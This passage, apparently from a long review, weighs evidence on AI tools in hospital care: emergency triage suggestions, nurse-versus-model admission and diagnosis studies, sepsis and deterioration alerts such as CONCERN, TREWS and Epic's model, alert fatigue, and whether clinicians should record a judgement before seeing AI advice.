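| Patients needing critical care who got a high-acuity level | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Patients needing emergency surgery who got a high-acuity level | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| All patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

After the tool was introduced, nurses gave a high-acuity level to about four more of every 100 patients who needed critical care. They also put a slightly smaller share of all patients at levels 1 and 2, so the gain didn't come from marking more people as urgent. This is a strong reason to want such a tool in triage.

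The change for patients who had emergency surgery was not statistically significant. In both periods, about six in ten of these patients did not get a high-acuity level. Some could probably wait safely, since a person with early appendicitis may need an operation that night but not a doctor within ten minutes. But the man with stomach pain may have an abdominal emergency, and the study found no sign that the tool helps with those.

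The researchers compared the departments with their own past, not with similar departments working without the tool at the same time, so anything else that changed could explain part of the result. The 180 days before launch and the 180 days after fell in different halves of the year, and winter patients differ from summer patients. The first department went live in May 2021, so its baseline probably included a pandemic winter. New training or more interest in triage could also have improved the nurses' decisions. The staggered launches help a little, because a single outside event is unlikely to have affected all three departments at the same stage. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may account for some of the changes.

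The study also had company funding, and Scott Levin, first author of the economic evaluation, works for Danaher Diagnostics. These ties are a reason to want an independent team to repeat the work, though they don't make the counts wrong. Independent replication matters especially because hospitals can profit from assigning less urgent triage levels. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on how costs are counted. They link the gain to faster patient flow, which came partly from moving people out of level 3 and into quick-treatment streams for minor problems. If the tool moves the wrong people into those streams, the hospital earns more while undertriaging them.

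Better-controlled evidence is scarce. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies from 2020 to 2025. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) has since reported a trial that randomised 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage or one of two conventional scales. Compared with one of those scales, the AI-supported system cut the odds of dying in the department by 61 percent and the complication rate from 10.25 to 4.42 percent. It seems unlikely that better sorting alone could do this much. The narrow margin of error would also normally require about 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in those two groups, an extraordinarily high number for an emergency department. The result needs repeating elsewhere before a hospital relies on it.

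### What an agreement rate leaves unknown

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement did better than the tool alone, and those with lower agreement did worse.

A nurse who accepted every suggestion would do as well as the tool on the same patients. The nurses who often agreed with the tool did better than it, so as a group they must have overruled it sometimes and improved more acuity levels than they worsened. The other nurses overruled it more often and, on balance, made the levels worse. They may have been less experienced or worked busier shifts, so disagreeing more often may not have caused their worse results. Still, the finding is evidence against treating a high override rate as a sign of healthy oversight.

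A high rate of agreement with the tool doesn't prove good judgement, since a doctor who approves everything unread has one too. Two nurses with the same rate can also get very different results. Suppose each sees 1,000 patients, and the tool suggests the wrong level for 100 of them. Nurse A looks at every patient and overrules the tool when something seems wrong. Nurse B hardly looks, and overrules it mainly when the department is too full for another level 2 patient.

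| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 920 | 920 |
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 60 | 20 |
| Right suggestions replaced with a wrong level | 20 | 60 |
| Patients left with a wrong level | 60 | 140 |

Both nurses agree with the tool 92 percent of the time, but Nurse B leaves more than twice as many patients at a wrong level. She also leaves more errors than the 100 that would have remained if she had accepted all of the tool's ratings.

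A hospital needs to know which level each nurse would have chosen before seeing the suggestion to tell these nurses apart. If the tool suggests 3 and the final level is 3, the hospital can't tell from the usual log whether the nurse chose 3 herself, switched from 2 to match the tool, or never formed a view. Having her record a level before she sees the suggestion would distinguish switching from already agreeing. It may also change how she thinks, which is a matter of workflow design.

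A nurse's first level can still be a token entry, because she could type 3 for everyone if she expects the tool to correct her. The hospital therefore also has to check who was right whenever her first level differed from the suggestion, even if she later accepted it. Patient outcomes help, but triage can alter them. If she moves a patient up to level 2 and early antibiotics keep him out of intensive care, her decision will look wrong in the outcome data. Experts who review the notes without knowing who chose which level could catch some of these cases. They should also review a sample of cases where the nurse and the tool agreed from the start, because both may have missed the same thing.

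This is feasible for a large hospital group. If nurses dispute 8 percent of suggestions and 3 percent of those patients need critical care, then 21,000 visits would produce about 50 disputed critical-care cases. The three departments in the study by Taylor and colleagues saw that many patients in about six weeks. A single nurse would need years to see that many, so the hospital could use the data to judge the arrangement but not to rank its nurses.

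### The case against protecting the step

The table of one patient's journey marked assigning the acuity level as a step to protect. But if software predicts better than nurses do, a hospital could reasonably ask why it should pay nurses to judge every patient's acuity.

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) had triage nurses in the Mount Sinai system in New York predict, at the end of triage, whether the hospital would admit each patient. Over two months they collected predictions for 46,912 visits and compared them with those of a model trained on earlier visits. The nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and identified 64.8 percent of the patients who were later admitted. At one setting, the model was right 85.4 percent of the time and identified 70.8 percent. At another, it was right 86.7 percent of the time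 alone and 86.2 percent when the researchers added the nurses' predictions, so adding them did not seem to improve accuracy.

Language models have also done well on emergency cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians, using the written records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

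| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The gap between o1 and the two physicians was widest at triage, when the records held the least information. Across 76 patients, o1 produced 9 more correct diagnosis lists than one physician and 13 more than the other. The sample is small, but o1's lead is hard to dismiss, especially since newer models have replaced it.

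### What admission and diagnosis leave out

Neither study measured whether anyone chose the right acuity level. The nurses at Mount Sinai used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level American scale. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* describes it as a tool for prioritising care rather than predicting where patients will go afterwards. A high acuity level often did not lead to admission at Mount Sinai, where the hospitals admitted only 64.8 percent of the patients at level 1 and 38.6 percent of those at level 2.

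A diagnosis is closer to acuity but doesn't determine it, since two people with pneumonia can need very different levels of urgency. In an earlier version of the Boston paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues explain that they chose only admitted patients. Triage also has to separate those patients from the much larger number who can go home, which the study didn't test. In a separate experiment with written cases, they counted how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses appeared on each list at triage. On this measure, the closest to acuity in the paper, the model showed no significant advantage over the doctors.

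The nurse's judgement was also part of the input in both studies. The Mount Sinai model used the nurse's triage level and note, and the triage level was among its strongest predictors. Adding her yes-or-no answer therefore gave the model a cruder version of information it already had. In Boston, o1 received the triage nurse's note and acuity number. These results are good evidence that software can make excellent use of a nurse's assessment, but they can't show how it would perform without one.

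Nover and colleagues may have lost some of the nurses' knowledge when they combined the predictions. They counted the nurse's answer as a vote and predicted admission only if more than half of the votes favoured it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to favour admission, so the nurse could never correct the model when it missed one. The yes-or-no answers also didn't record how confident the nurses were. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work by Cameron and others in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident. Accuracy is also an easy measure to score well on here, because only roughly one patient in five was admitted. Predicting that everyone would go home would have been right about 80 percent of the time, almost as often as the nurses were.

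In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that described the Boston task as emergency room decisions. He pointed out that the task was a blinded second opinion on diagnosis, with no patient to manage in real time. In the same collection, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors fell mostly on elderly people or those who speak little English, a good average score would not show it.

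A model that reads the nurse's note and suggests a diagnosis she hadn't considered might still save a life. That is a reason to use it in addition to her assessment, not instead of it.

### Voice, breathing and appearance

The main reason to protect this step is still that some cues never reach the record. Adam Rodman, who co-authored the Boston study, told Narang for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that he talks to patients, looks at them and hears the hesitation in their voices. The physicians in his study could not do this because they worked from the same text as the model.

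Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd (2025), in *Nurses' experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*, interviewed six nurses whose patients had begun to describe their symptoms in forms and chats instead of on the telephone. The nurses missed the cues that the researchers call the "clinical ear": a patient's breathing, cough, tone, mood and expressions of pain. One nurse said that nearly everyone with a blocked nose ticked "breathing difficulties". In another case, a written description of stomach pain sounded so serious that a nurse booked a same-day emergency appointment, but the patient missed it and replied several days later.

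In these examples, cases were judged too urgent. A missing cue can therefore waste an appointment as well as leave a sick person waiting. To compensate, the nurses asked more questions, telephoned the patient or booked a visit when they were unsure, which all took time. The new system also helped them by letting patients send photographs of wounds and rashes.

Luo and Lu use these interviews in their argument about AI triage, but the Swedish nurses worked with forms and messages, not an algorithm's suggestions. Six people's accounts, collected in 2019 and 2020, also can't show that hearing a patient makes triage more accurate, because a nurse may feel surer afterward without being right more often.

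The larger studies offer some indirect support. At Mount Sinai, the part of the model that used structured data, such as vital signs and the triage level, scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Adding the nurses' notes raised the score to 0.894. The notes therefore held useful information that the structured data lacked, although it could have been about the patient's history rather than his appearance. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the nurses who often agreed with the tool still improved on it, as one would expect if they noticed things it couldn't detect. The nurses who agreed less had the same chance to see and hear their patients, but they did worse than the tool. Seeing and hearing the patient isn't enough, because the nurse also has to know how much weight to give each cue.

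A hospital could test this by having nurses name the cue behind each disagreement with the tool. If "grey and sweating" predicted critical care among patients the tool had placed at level 3, the hospital would have good evidence for protecting that observation. If "seems anxious" predicted nothing, the hospital could teach nurses to rely on that cue less.

Software may eventually pick up these cues. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AI scribes and passive monitoring could help researchers study how people and machines use sounds and images. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that a system of several models might emulate a physician within two or three years. This argument for protection would weaken if a camera and microphone at the triage desk could reliably detect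 grey skin and short answers. A more capable model would not weaken it much if it still read only the same vital signs and notes.

### Whether software can pick out the simple cases

A common compromise is to let AI handle the simple patients so that nurses have time for the difficult ones. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 emergency nurses in Shanghai, ten of whom had used an AI triage system. The nurses expected AI to reduce their workload and leave more time for complex cases, but worried about how accurately it would classify those cases. They were also unsure how the work was divided between them and the software.

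Deciding which patients are simple is itself a judgement of acuity. If nurses assess only the patients whom the software marks as urgent or uncertain, they never assess those it has wrongly placed at level 4.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, add that models do best on common presentations and fail on rare, atypical ones. They also warn that automating easy cases makes clinicians complacent and erodes their skills, because they then see only the hardest patients. This is plausible because a nurse who rarely sees ordinary stomach pain may find it harder to recognise the unusual kind. But their argument is about medical AI in general, and they present no data from triage desks.

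However, most patients at the lowest levels have minor problems. Mount Sinai admitted 1.9 percent of patients at level 4 and 0.5 percent at level 5. Spending two extra minutes on each of 1,000 patients at level 4 would take 33 hours, which a crowded department could use better. Only about 19 of those patients would need admission, and many of them would be in no immediate danger.

However, those low rates come from patients whom a nurse had already assessed as level 4. They don't show how many dangerous cases would be placed there if software sorted patients alone. A sensible compromise is to protect time for a nurse to look briefly at everyone, and to save the longer assessment for patients the nurse is still unsure about. A nurse can see in seconds that a man with a sore wrist is walking, talking and breathing normally. After that, a mistake between levels 4 and 5 will probably only make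 him wait longer.

The three US departments could provide a better test. After they introduced the tool, they assigned about 10,500 more patients to level 4 or 5 than they would have at the earlier rates. If hardly any of those patients went on to need critical care or emergency surgery, departments could let the tool choose between the lowest levels with much less checking. A nurse would still need to see each patient first, because a nurse did so for every patient in that study.

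## Escalation where deterioration alerts are in use

Suppose the man with stomach pain is now on a surgical ward with deterioration alerts, and it is two in the morning. For him to get help, somebody has to notice that his condition has changed, work out what the change might mean, decide to call, reach the right doctor and get that doctor to act. Somebody later has to check whether the treatment worked.

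| Step | What an alert can contribute | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | Checks the record day and night | Notice what nobody has charted, such as confusion or cold hands |
| Interpret it | Gives a risk score, sometimes with the readings behind it | Examine him and think about causes |
| Decide to call | Gives the nurse a reason to call | Decide what to do when the score and the patient disagree |
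| Reach someone | Pages a team, if the hospital has set this up | Find out who is responsible and keep trying if nobody answers |
| Get a response | Shows the doctor the same score | Explain the worry and get the doctor to come |
| Check that it worked | Updates the score when new readings arrive | Take the readings, look at him again and call again if necessary |

*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures to rescue patients in hospitals with rapid-response teams to the first three steps, which depend on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. One remedy is to alert the rapid-response team directly. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a system that did this for abnormal vital signs in two ward areas of a British hospital.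 Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. The study compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes on the wards could explain part of the fall in deaths. The system covered only vital signs, which may still look normal when a nurse first becomes worried.

### CONCERN and the traces of a nurse's worry

Nurses who are worried about a patient change how they take measurements, often before the patient's vital signs have changed much (CU Anschutz). CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, is a risk model that detects this behaviour in the record. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, gives examples such as taking vital signs more often than usual, taking readings in the middle of the night, and giving more as-needed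 medicines. The model updates its score every hour and displays it as green, yellow or red. Clinicians can click on the score for details, but it doesn't interrupt them.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains the problem CONCERN is meant to solve. Nurses write their concerns in comments throughout the electronic record, where colleagues rarely read them. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. CONCERN gives the whole team a similar signal, so it may help most once a nurse has noticed something and needs others to take it seriously.

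A cluster-randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, tested the system for a year. The researchers randomised hospital units rather than patients, which makes sense for a display that a whole team sees. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 units in two health systems, and 0.55 percent of patients in the CONCERN group died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent with usual care. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu, summarising the trial for JournalFeed, reports 60,893 hospital encounters and a 35.6 percent reduction in the instantaneous risk of death.

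Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that the risk of sepsis fell by 7.5 percent and that patients in the CONCERN group were about 25 percent more likely to be transferred to intensive care. The increase in transfers accompanied fewer deaths, which suggests that staff were calling for help earlier, not that patients had become sicker. The university also reported that stays were more than half a day shorter, but the researchers later corrected their length-of-stay result to a reduction of about 4 percent.

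This is the best evidence that a deterioration alert can save lives, and it comes from a system that depends on nurses' judgement. But deaths were rare. If the two groups were about the same size, there were roughly 450 deaths, or six per unit, so a few units with unusually sick patients could have affected the raw rates. The adjusted result partly accounts for this. A one-third reduction in the risk of death is still a very large effect for a coloured display, and another trial should test it in different hospitals. We also can't tell from the trial which step of escalation improved. Doctors might have come sooner when nurses called, or nurses might have called sooner because the display supported them.

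### TREWS and the value of a quick response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) screens for sepsis and asks clinicians to record whether they agree with each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports on two years of its use in five hospitals. TREWS generated 31,591 alerts from 469,419 encounters and identified 82 percent of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts, 73 percent of them within three hours. By comparison, clinicians respond to only 6 to 45 percent of alerts from most such systems.

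Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. They judged that the patient did not have sepsis in the other 17,400 or so, but they still had to interpret each of these alerts before deciding on treatment.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. These clinicians valued the system as a "second pair of eyes" but wanted to check its alerts against the patient. The hospital had therefore set TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. This made the alerts somewhat later, but staff could verify them at the bedside. One clinician worried that colleagues would rely on the tool to decide what to do and stop assessing patients, and had already seen this happen.

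The main outcome study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. Physician's Weekly reports that adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Among patients the system also flagged as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The same article notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company.

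All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick confirmation with slow or no confirmation, rather than care with and without TREWS. The slower group may have included patients with confusing symptoms, or patients on wards where nobody was free to look. The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. The result is a good reason to get a clinician to the bedside promptly, but it can't show how many deaths TREWS prevented.

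### What the pooled trials show

In their review *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (September 2026) pooled randomised trials of three approaches. Rule-based systems apply fixed criteria, predictive systems use a statistical or machine-learning model, and continuous monitoring collects readings from sensors. The main comparison of deaths included six trials.

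| Compared with usual care | Odds of death | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alerts | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Predictive alerts | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

A value below 1 means lower odds of death. The interval for predictive alerts ranges from a drop in the odds of more than a third to more than a doubling, so these trials don't show whether such alerts help or harm. The main comparison did not include CONCERN, whose trial covered both acute wards and intensive care. Some of the trials also had practical problems on the wards. In one, staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with a risk display, which could have made the display seem less effective than it was.

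Results from emergency departments look better. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with sepsis alerts. A doctor is usually close by in an emergency department, so an alert that helps someone notice sepsis may lead quickly to treatment. On a ward at night, the nurse still has to find a doctor and persuade one to come.

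Yin and colleagues suggest several reasons an accurate model may not help patients. Staff may not change their decisions, nobody may be clearly responsible for acting, or the alert may arrive after staff already know the patient is deteriorating. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for VITAL-MD, a trial on general wards in South Korea that introduces the alert to different clusters at different times. The trial has no results yet, and some of the team work for VUNO, a medical AI company.

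### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had shown how well it worked. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites later research on admitted patients, which found that the standard alert identified 33 percent of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

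Part of the problem was timing, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases overall. That fell to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert that follows the doctor's suspicion can't help anyone notice the patient, though it may still remind staff to finish the treatment.

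Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It did better than the old version at every site. When the researchers set both versions to identify 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the old version's. In the cases the new version caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the site. Findings about the old version therefore shouldn't be used to judge the new one, though more than 100 organisations were still using the old version as of August 2025.

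### How many alerts are false

Three numbers determine how many alerts are false. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, *specificity* is the share of patients without it who don't, and *prevalence* is how common the condition is. For N patients:

true alerts = N × prevalence × sensitivity

false alerts = N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The next table applies the formulas to Wong and colleagues' results for the new Epic model. It counts patients who trigger at least one alert.

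| Per 1,000 patients | University of Michigan | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83% | 96% |
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 18 |
| True alerts | 25 | 11 |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert | 16 | 7 |
| False alerts | 163 | 39 |

At Michigan, staff would check 188 patients to find 25 with sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, they would spend about 31 hours, or an hour and a quarter for each case found. That time might be very well spent if most of the 25 would otherwise have waited until morning, but not if their nurses had already called for help. An alert can also be useful when the patient doesn't have sepsis, because they may be bleeding or have another serious problem.

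The software would miss more patients than the 16 who had no alert. It does not give a usable score in the first hour if a blood count is missing, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them, about 59 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, and the software gave a timely alert for 25 of them.

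A hospital can lower the threshold to catch more cases, but it will also get more false alerts. It may get far more alerts than the table suggests, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Staff who evaluated every score above the threshold would evaluate between 24 and 69 scores, depending on the site, for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and they simulated a version that sends no more alerts for eight hours after the first. This would spare staff a lot of interruptions. But if a nurse responded to an alert about the man with stomach pain at ten in the evening and found him stable, and he got worse at two, the software would not alert her again.

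### Reflex dismissal and false reassurance

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore or dismiss alerts after getting too many that needed no action. In Limongi's editorial, a ward nurse gets her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient she considers stable, and after weeks of false alarms she dismisses it by reflex. At Michigan's rates, a nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 87 percent of the time, so she would come to believe this was safe until she dismissed one of the 13 percent that were correct.

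At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the original Epic model's alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts this with TREWS, whose developers worked closely with nurses and intensive care doctors, but notes that the two systems also differed in their data, targets and support. The 89 percent figure for TREWS is for alerts evaluated rather than acknowledged, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, the TREWS results show that alert fatigue isn't inevitable, even when most alerts turn out not to be sepsis.

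Alert fatigue also occurs with warning scores that don't use machine learning. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, point to the many false positives from NEWS2, the British warning score, as a cause.

The opposite failure occurs when no alert appears and staff are too reassured by this. The absence of an alert is some evidence that a patient is well, but it is easy to overrate. At Michigan, 98 percent of patients without an alert did not develop sepsis, compared with 96 percent of all patients. Patients without an alert therefore had a risk of about 2 percent, down from an average of about 4 percent.

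A patient who worries his nurse is at higher risk than the average patient. Suppose the man with stomach pain has a 30 percent chance of sepsis, given his cold hands and new confusion. If the model is as accurate for patients like him as for everyone else, 12 in 100 such patients would have sepsis but no alert, and 58 would have neither. Without an alert, his risk is therefore 12 out of 70, or about 17 percent. The nurse should still call, because that is four times the average patient's risk before checking for an alert.

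Nobody knows how often nurses delay a call for help because no alert has gone off. A hospital can count dismissed alerts in its logs, but the logs don't record a nurse's decision to wait. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues makes such delays plausible on a ward, but researchers still need to measure them there.

### A nurse's worry as a reason to call

Many of the signs that worry nurses are not numbers. A systematic review by Douw and colleagues, cited in *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service*, lists changes in breathing, circulation and mental state; shivering; agitation; pain; an unexpected course of illness; a patient who says he feels unwell; and the nurse's own observations. It also includes cases where a nurse is convinced that something is wrong but can't say why. Software that reads vital signs would detect only some of these.

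Melissa Beebe, the bone marrow transplant nurse who objected to the chest sensor at UC Davis Health, told Scientific American that the look or feel of a patient's skin sometimes worries her. She said nurses had noticed trouble much sooner than the sensor in the patients who were really sick, which is a stronger claim than the hospital made in its statement.

CONCERN's developers argue that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene without waiting for vital signs to change. Their trial gives this some indirect support, because fewer patients died when the system made signs of concern visible, but it didn't test a rule that lets nurses call whenever they are worried. The outreach service in the pilot accepted worry as a reason to visit, and most ward nurses who answered its questionnaire felt more confident afterwards. But confidence is weak evidence that patients did better, and a list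 of what worries nurses doesn't show how often worried nurses are right.

In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues favour simple triggers with a low threshold over scores that add up points. They also think staff need to feel ownership of the system. Low thresholds will produce more unnecessary calls, but a nurse who calls because she is worried has at least examined the patient and can tell the doctor what she saw.

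A hospital could find out how accurate nurses' worry is by asking them to record it with one click, whether or not they call, and then following what happens to the patients. It could compare the results with the software's alerts on the same ward. If worried nurses often identified patients whom the software missed, the hospital would have a strong argument for treating worry alone as a trigger.

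### Delays that a better model won't remove

Even a perfect prediction helps only if someone can act on it. With a more accurate sepsis model, Adam Hart, the emergency nurse, still wouldn't have had the authority to withhold fluids. The fluids could have put his patient at risk even if the patient had sepsis.

A shared score might make hierarchy less of an obstacle. A junior nurse who phones a senior doctor at night can point to a red score that he can see too. But if the score is green, he could use it as a reason to tell her to wait. The CONCERN trial doesn't show how often either happened.

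Gleason points out that nurses on a busy shift may take vital signs on time but chart them much later. The software then calculates a patient's risk from old readings just when the nurse has the least time to check on him in person. Requiring staff to evaluate every alert, as Elven Mitchell's hospital does, adds to their workload.

These accounts come from a few nurses, so they can't show how much delay each cause produces. Ede and colleagues' studies of ward escalation and the HSSIB investigation give more systematic evidence that staff struggle to identify the right team. A model could look up the on-call rota, but it can't settle a disagreement between two specialties over which of them is responsible for a patient.

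### If software took over the charting

CONCERN depends on nurses choosing when to take measurements and what to write. Hospitals are now buying AI assistants to do some of this work, with good reason. Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN trial, also chairs 25x5, an American Medical Informatics Association initiative to reduce clinicians' documentation burden.

Whether the CONCERN score would become less accurate if software did the charting probably depends on which part the software takes over. The trial did not test this, so this is an inference from how CONCERN works. If sensors recorded every patient's pulse and breathing every five minutes, an extra reading at 3 a.m. would no longer show that a nurse was worried. If software wrote a full comment for every patient, the presence of a comment would also be a weaker sign of concern.

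An assistant that only transcribes what a nurse says might do no harm, and might even improve the score. She would still decide whom to check and when, and the software could record the correct time even on a busy shift. This benefit would disappear if the assistant also prompted her to take each reading, because the pattern of readings would then reflect the software's prompts rather than her concern.

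Like CONCERN, the new Epic model is exposed to this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that it also uses nursing assessments. Before a hospital automates charting, it could test the new method on a few wards and check whether the risk scores still identify the same patients. If they don't, it could retrain the model or give nurses an "I'm worried about this patient" button, which would preserve the signal without the extra typing.

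### Which steps of escalation to protect

The field evidence supports protecting nurses' own checks on patients at set times, whether or not an alert has gone off. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the researchers chose a threshold that caught 60 percent of the scored sepsis cases at the four sites, so the model missed the other 40 percent.

Interpreting an alert also needs active attention, since most of the alerts clinicians evaluated in the TREWS hospitals turned out not to be sepsis. But not every alert needs the same amount. The TREWS researchers suggest prioritizing some patients' alerts, and a hospital could ask for a bedside visit for the highest scores and a quick look at the chart for the rest. It would have to check how many sick patients got only the chart review.

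The CONCERN result and the calculation about patients for whom no alert fires support protecting the decision to call, although nobody has tested such a rule directly. Nurses should be able to call because they are worried, with no minimum score. This takes little time, because few patients need a call on any one night.

There is much less evidence about what happens after the call. The main results from CONCERN, TREWS and the Epic validation cover deaths, transfers, alerts and predictions, but not how long nurses spent trying to reach a doctor, whether the doctor came, or whether anyone went back to the patient an hour later. Yin and colleagues want future trials to measure the time to bedside assessment and why staff don't respond. In the meantime, a hospital can record when a nurse first became worried, when the nurse called, when someone arrived and when someone next examined the patient.

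## Workflow designs that direct or require the clinician's judgement

A hospital that can't give its nurses more time can still change what they see on the screen and when they see it. It might hide a suggested triage level until the nurse has chosen her own, or mark the suggestions most likely to be wrong. Such changes usually cost less than extra staff, but most of the evidence for them comes from written cases, and some of them slow people down.

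### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Suppose the nurse examines the man with stomach pain, sees that he is grey and sweating, and enters level 2 before the software shows its suggestion of 3. She can then compare the two levels, and she already has a reason for hers. If the software had shown its 3 first, she would have needed a reason to change it. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with the first answer *anchoring*.

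*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The *clinician-first* group answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into a customised GPT-4, and then kept or revised their answers. The *AI-first* group read the AI's analysis before answering. In both groups, the AI could also set out where it and the physician disagreed.

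| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% | not reported |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did without it. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 16). This is evidence against assuming that clinicians make better decisions when they go before the AI.

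But the researchers didn't plant any errors, and the AI was better on average than the physicians, so following it usually helped. A hospital also needs to know which order works better when the advice is wrong. Reading the AI's answer first might also lead a triage nurse to neglect examining a patient, but the physicians couldn't make that mistake because their written cases already contained every finding.

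### Whether people revise their first view or defend it

Physicians in the clinician-first group did revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, usually for the better. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. This matters because going first would achieve little if clinicians then refused to change their minds.

Evidence also suggests that people defend their first view. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A nurse who has entered level 3 may therefore treat a matching suggestion as proof that she was right, even if she and the software relied on the same incorrect breathing rate.

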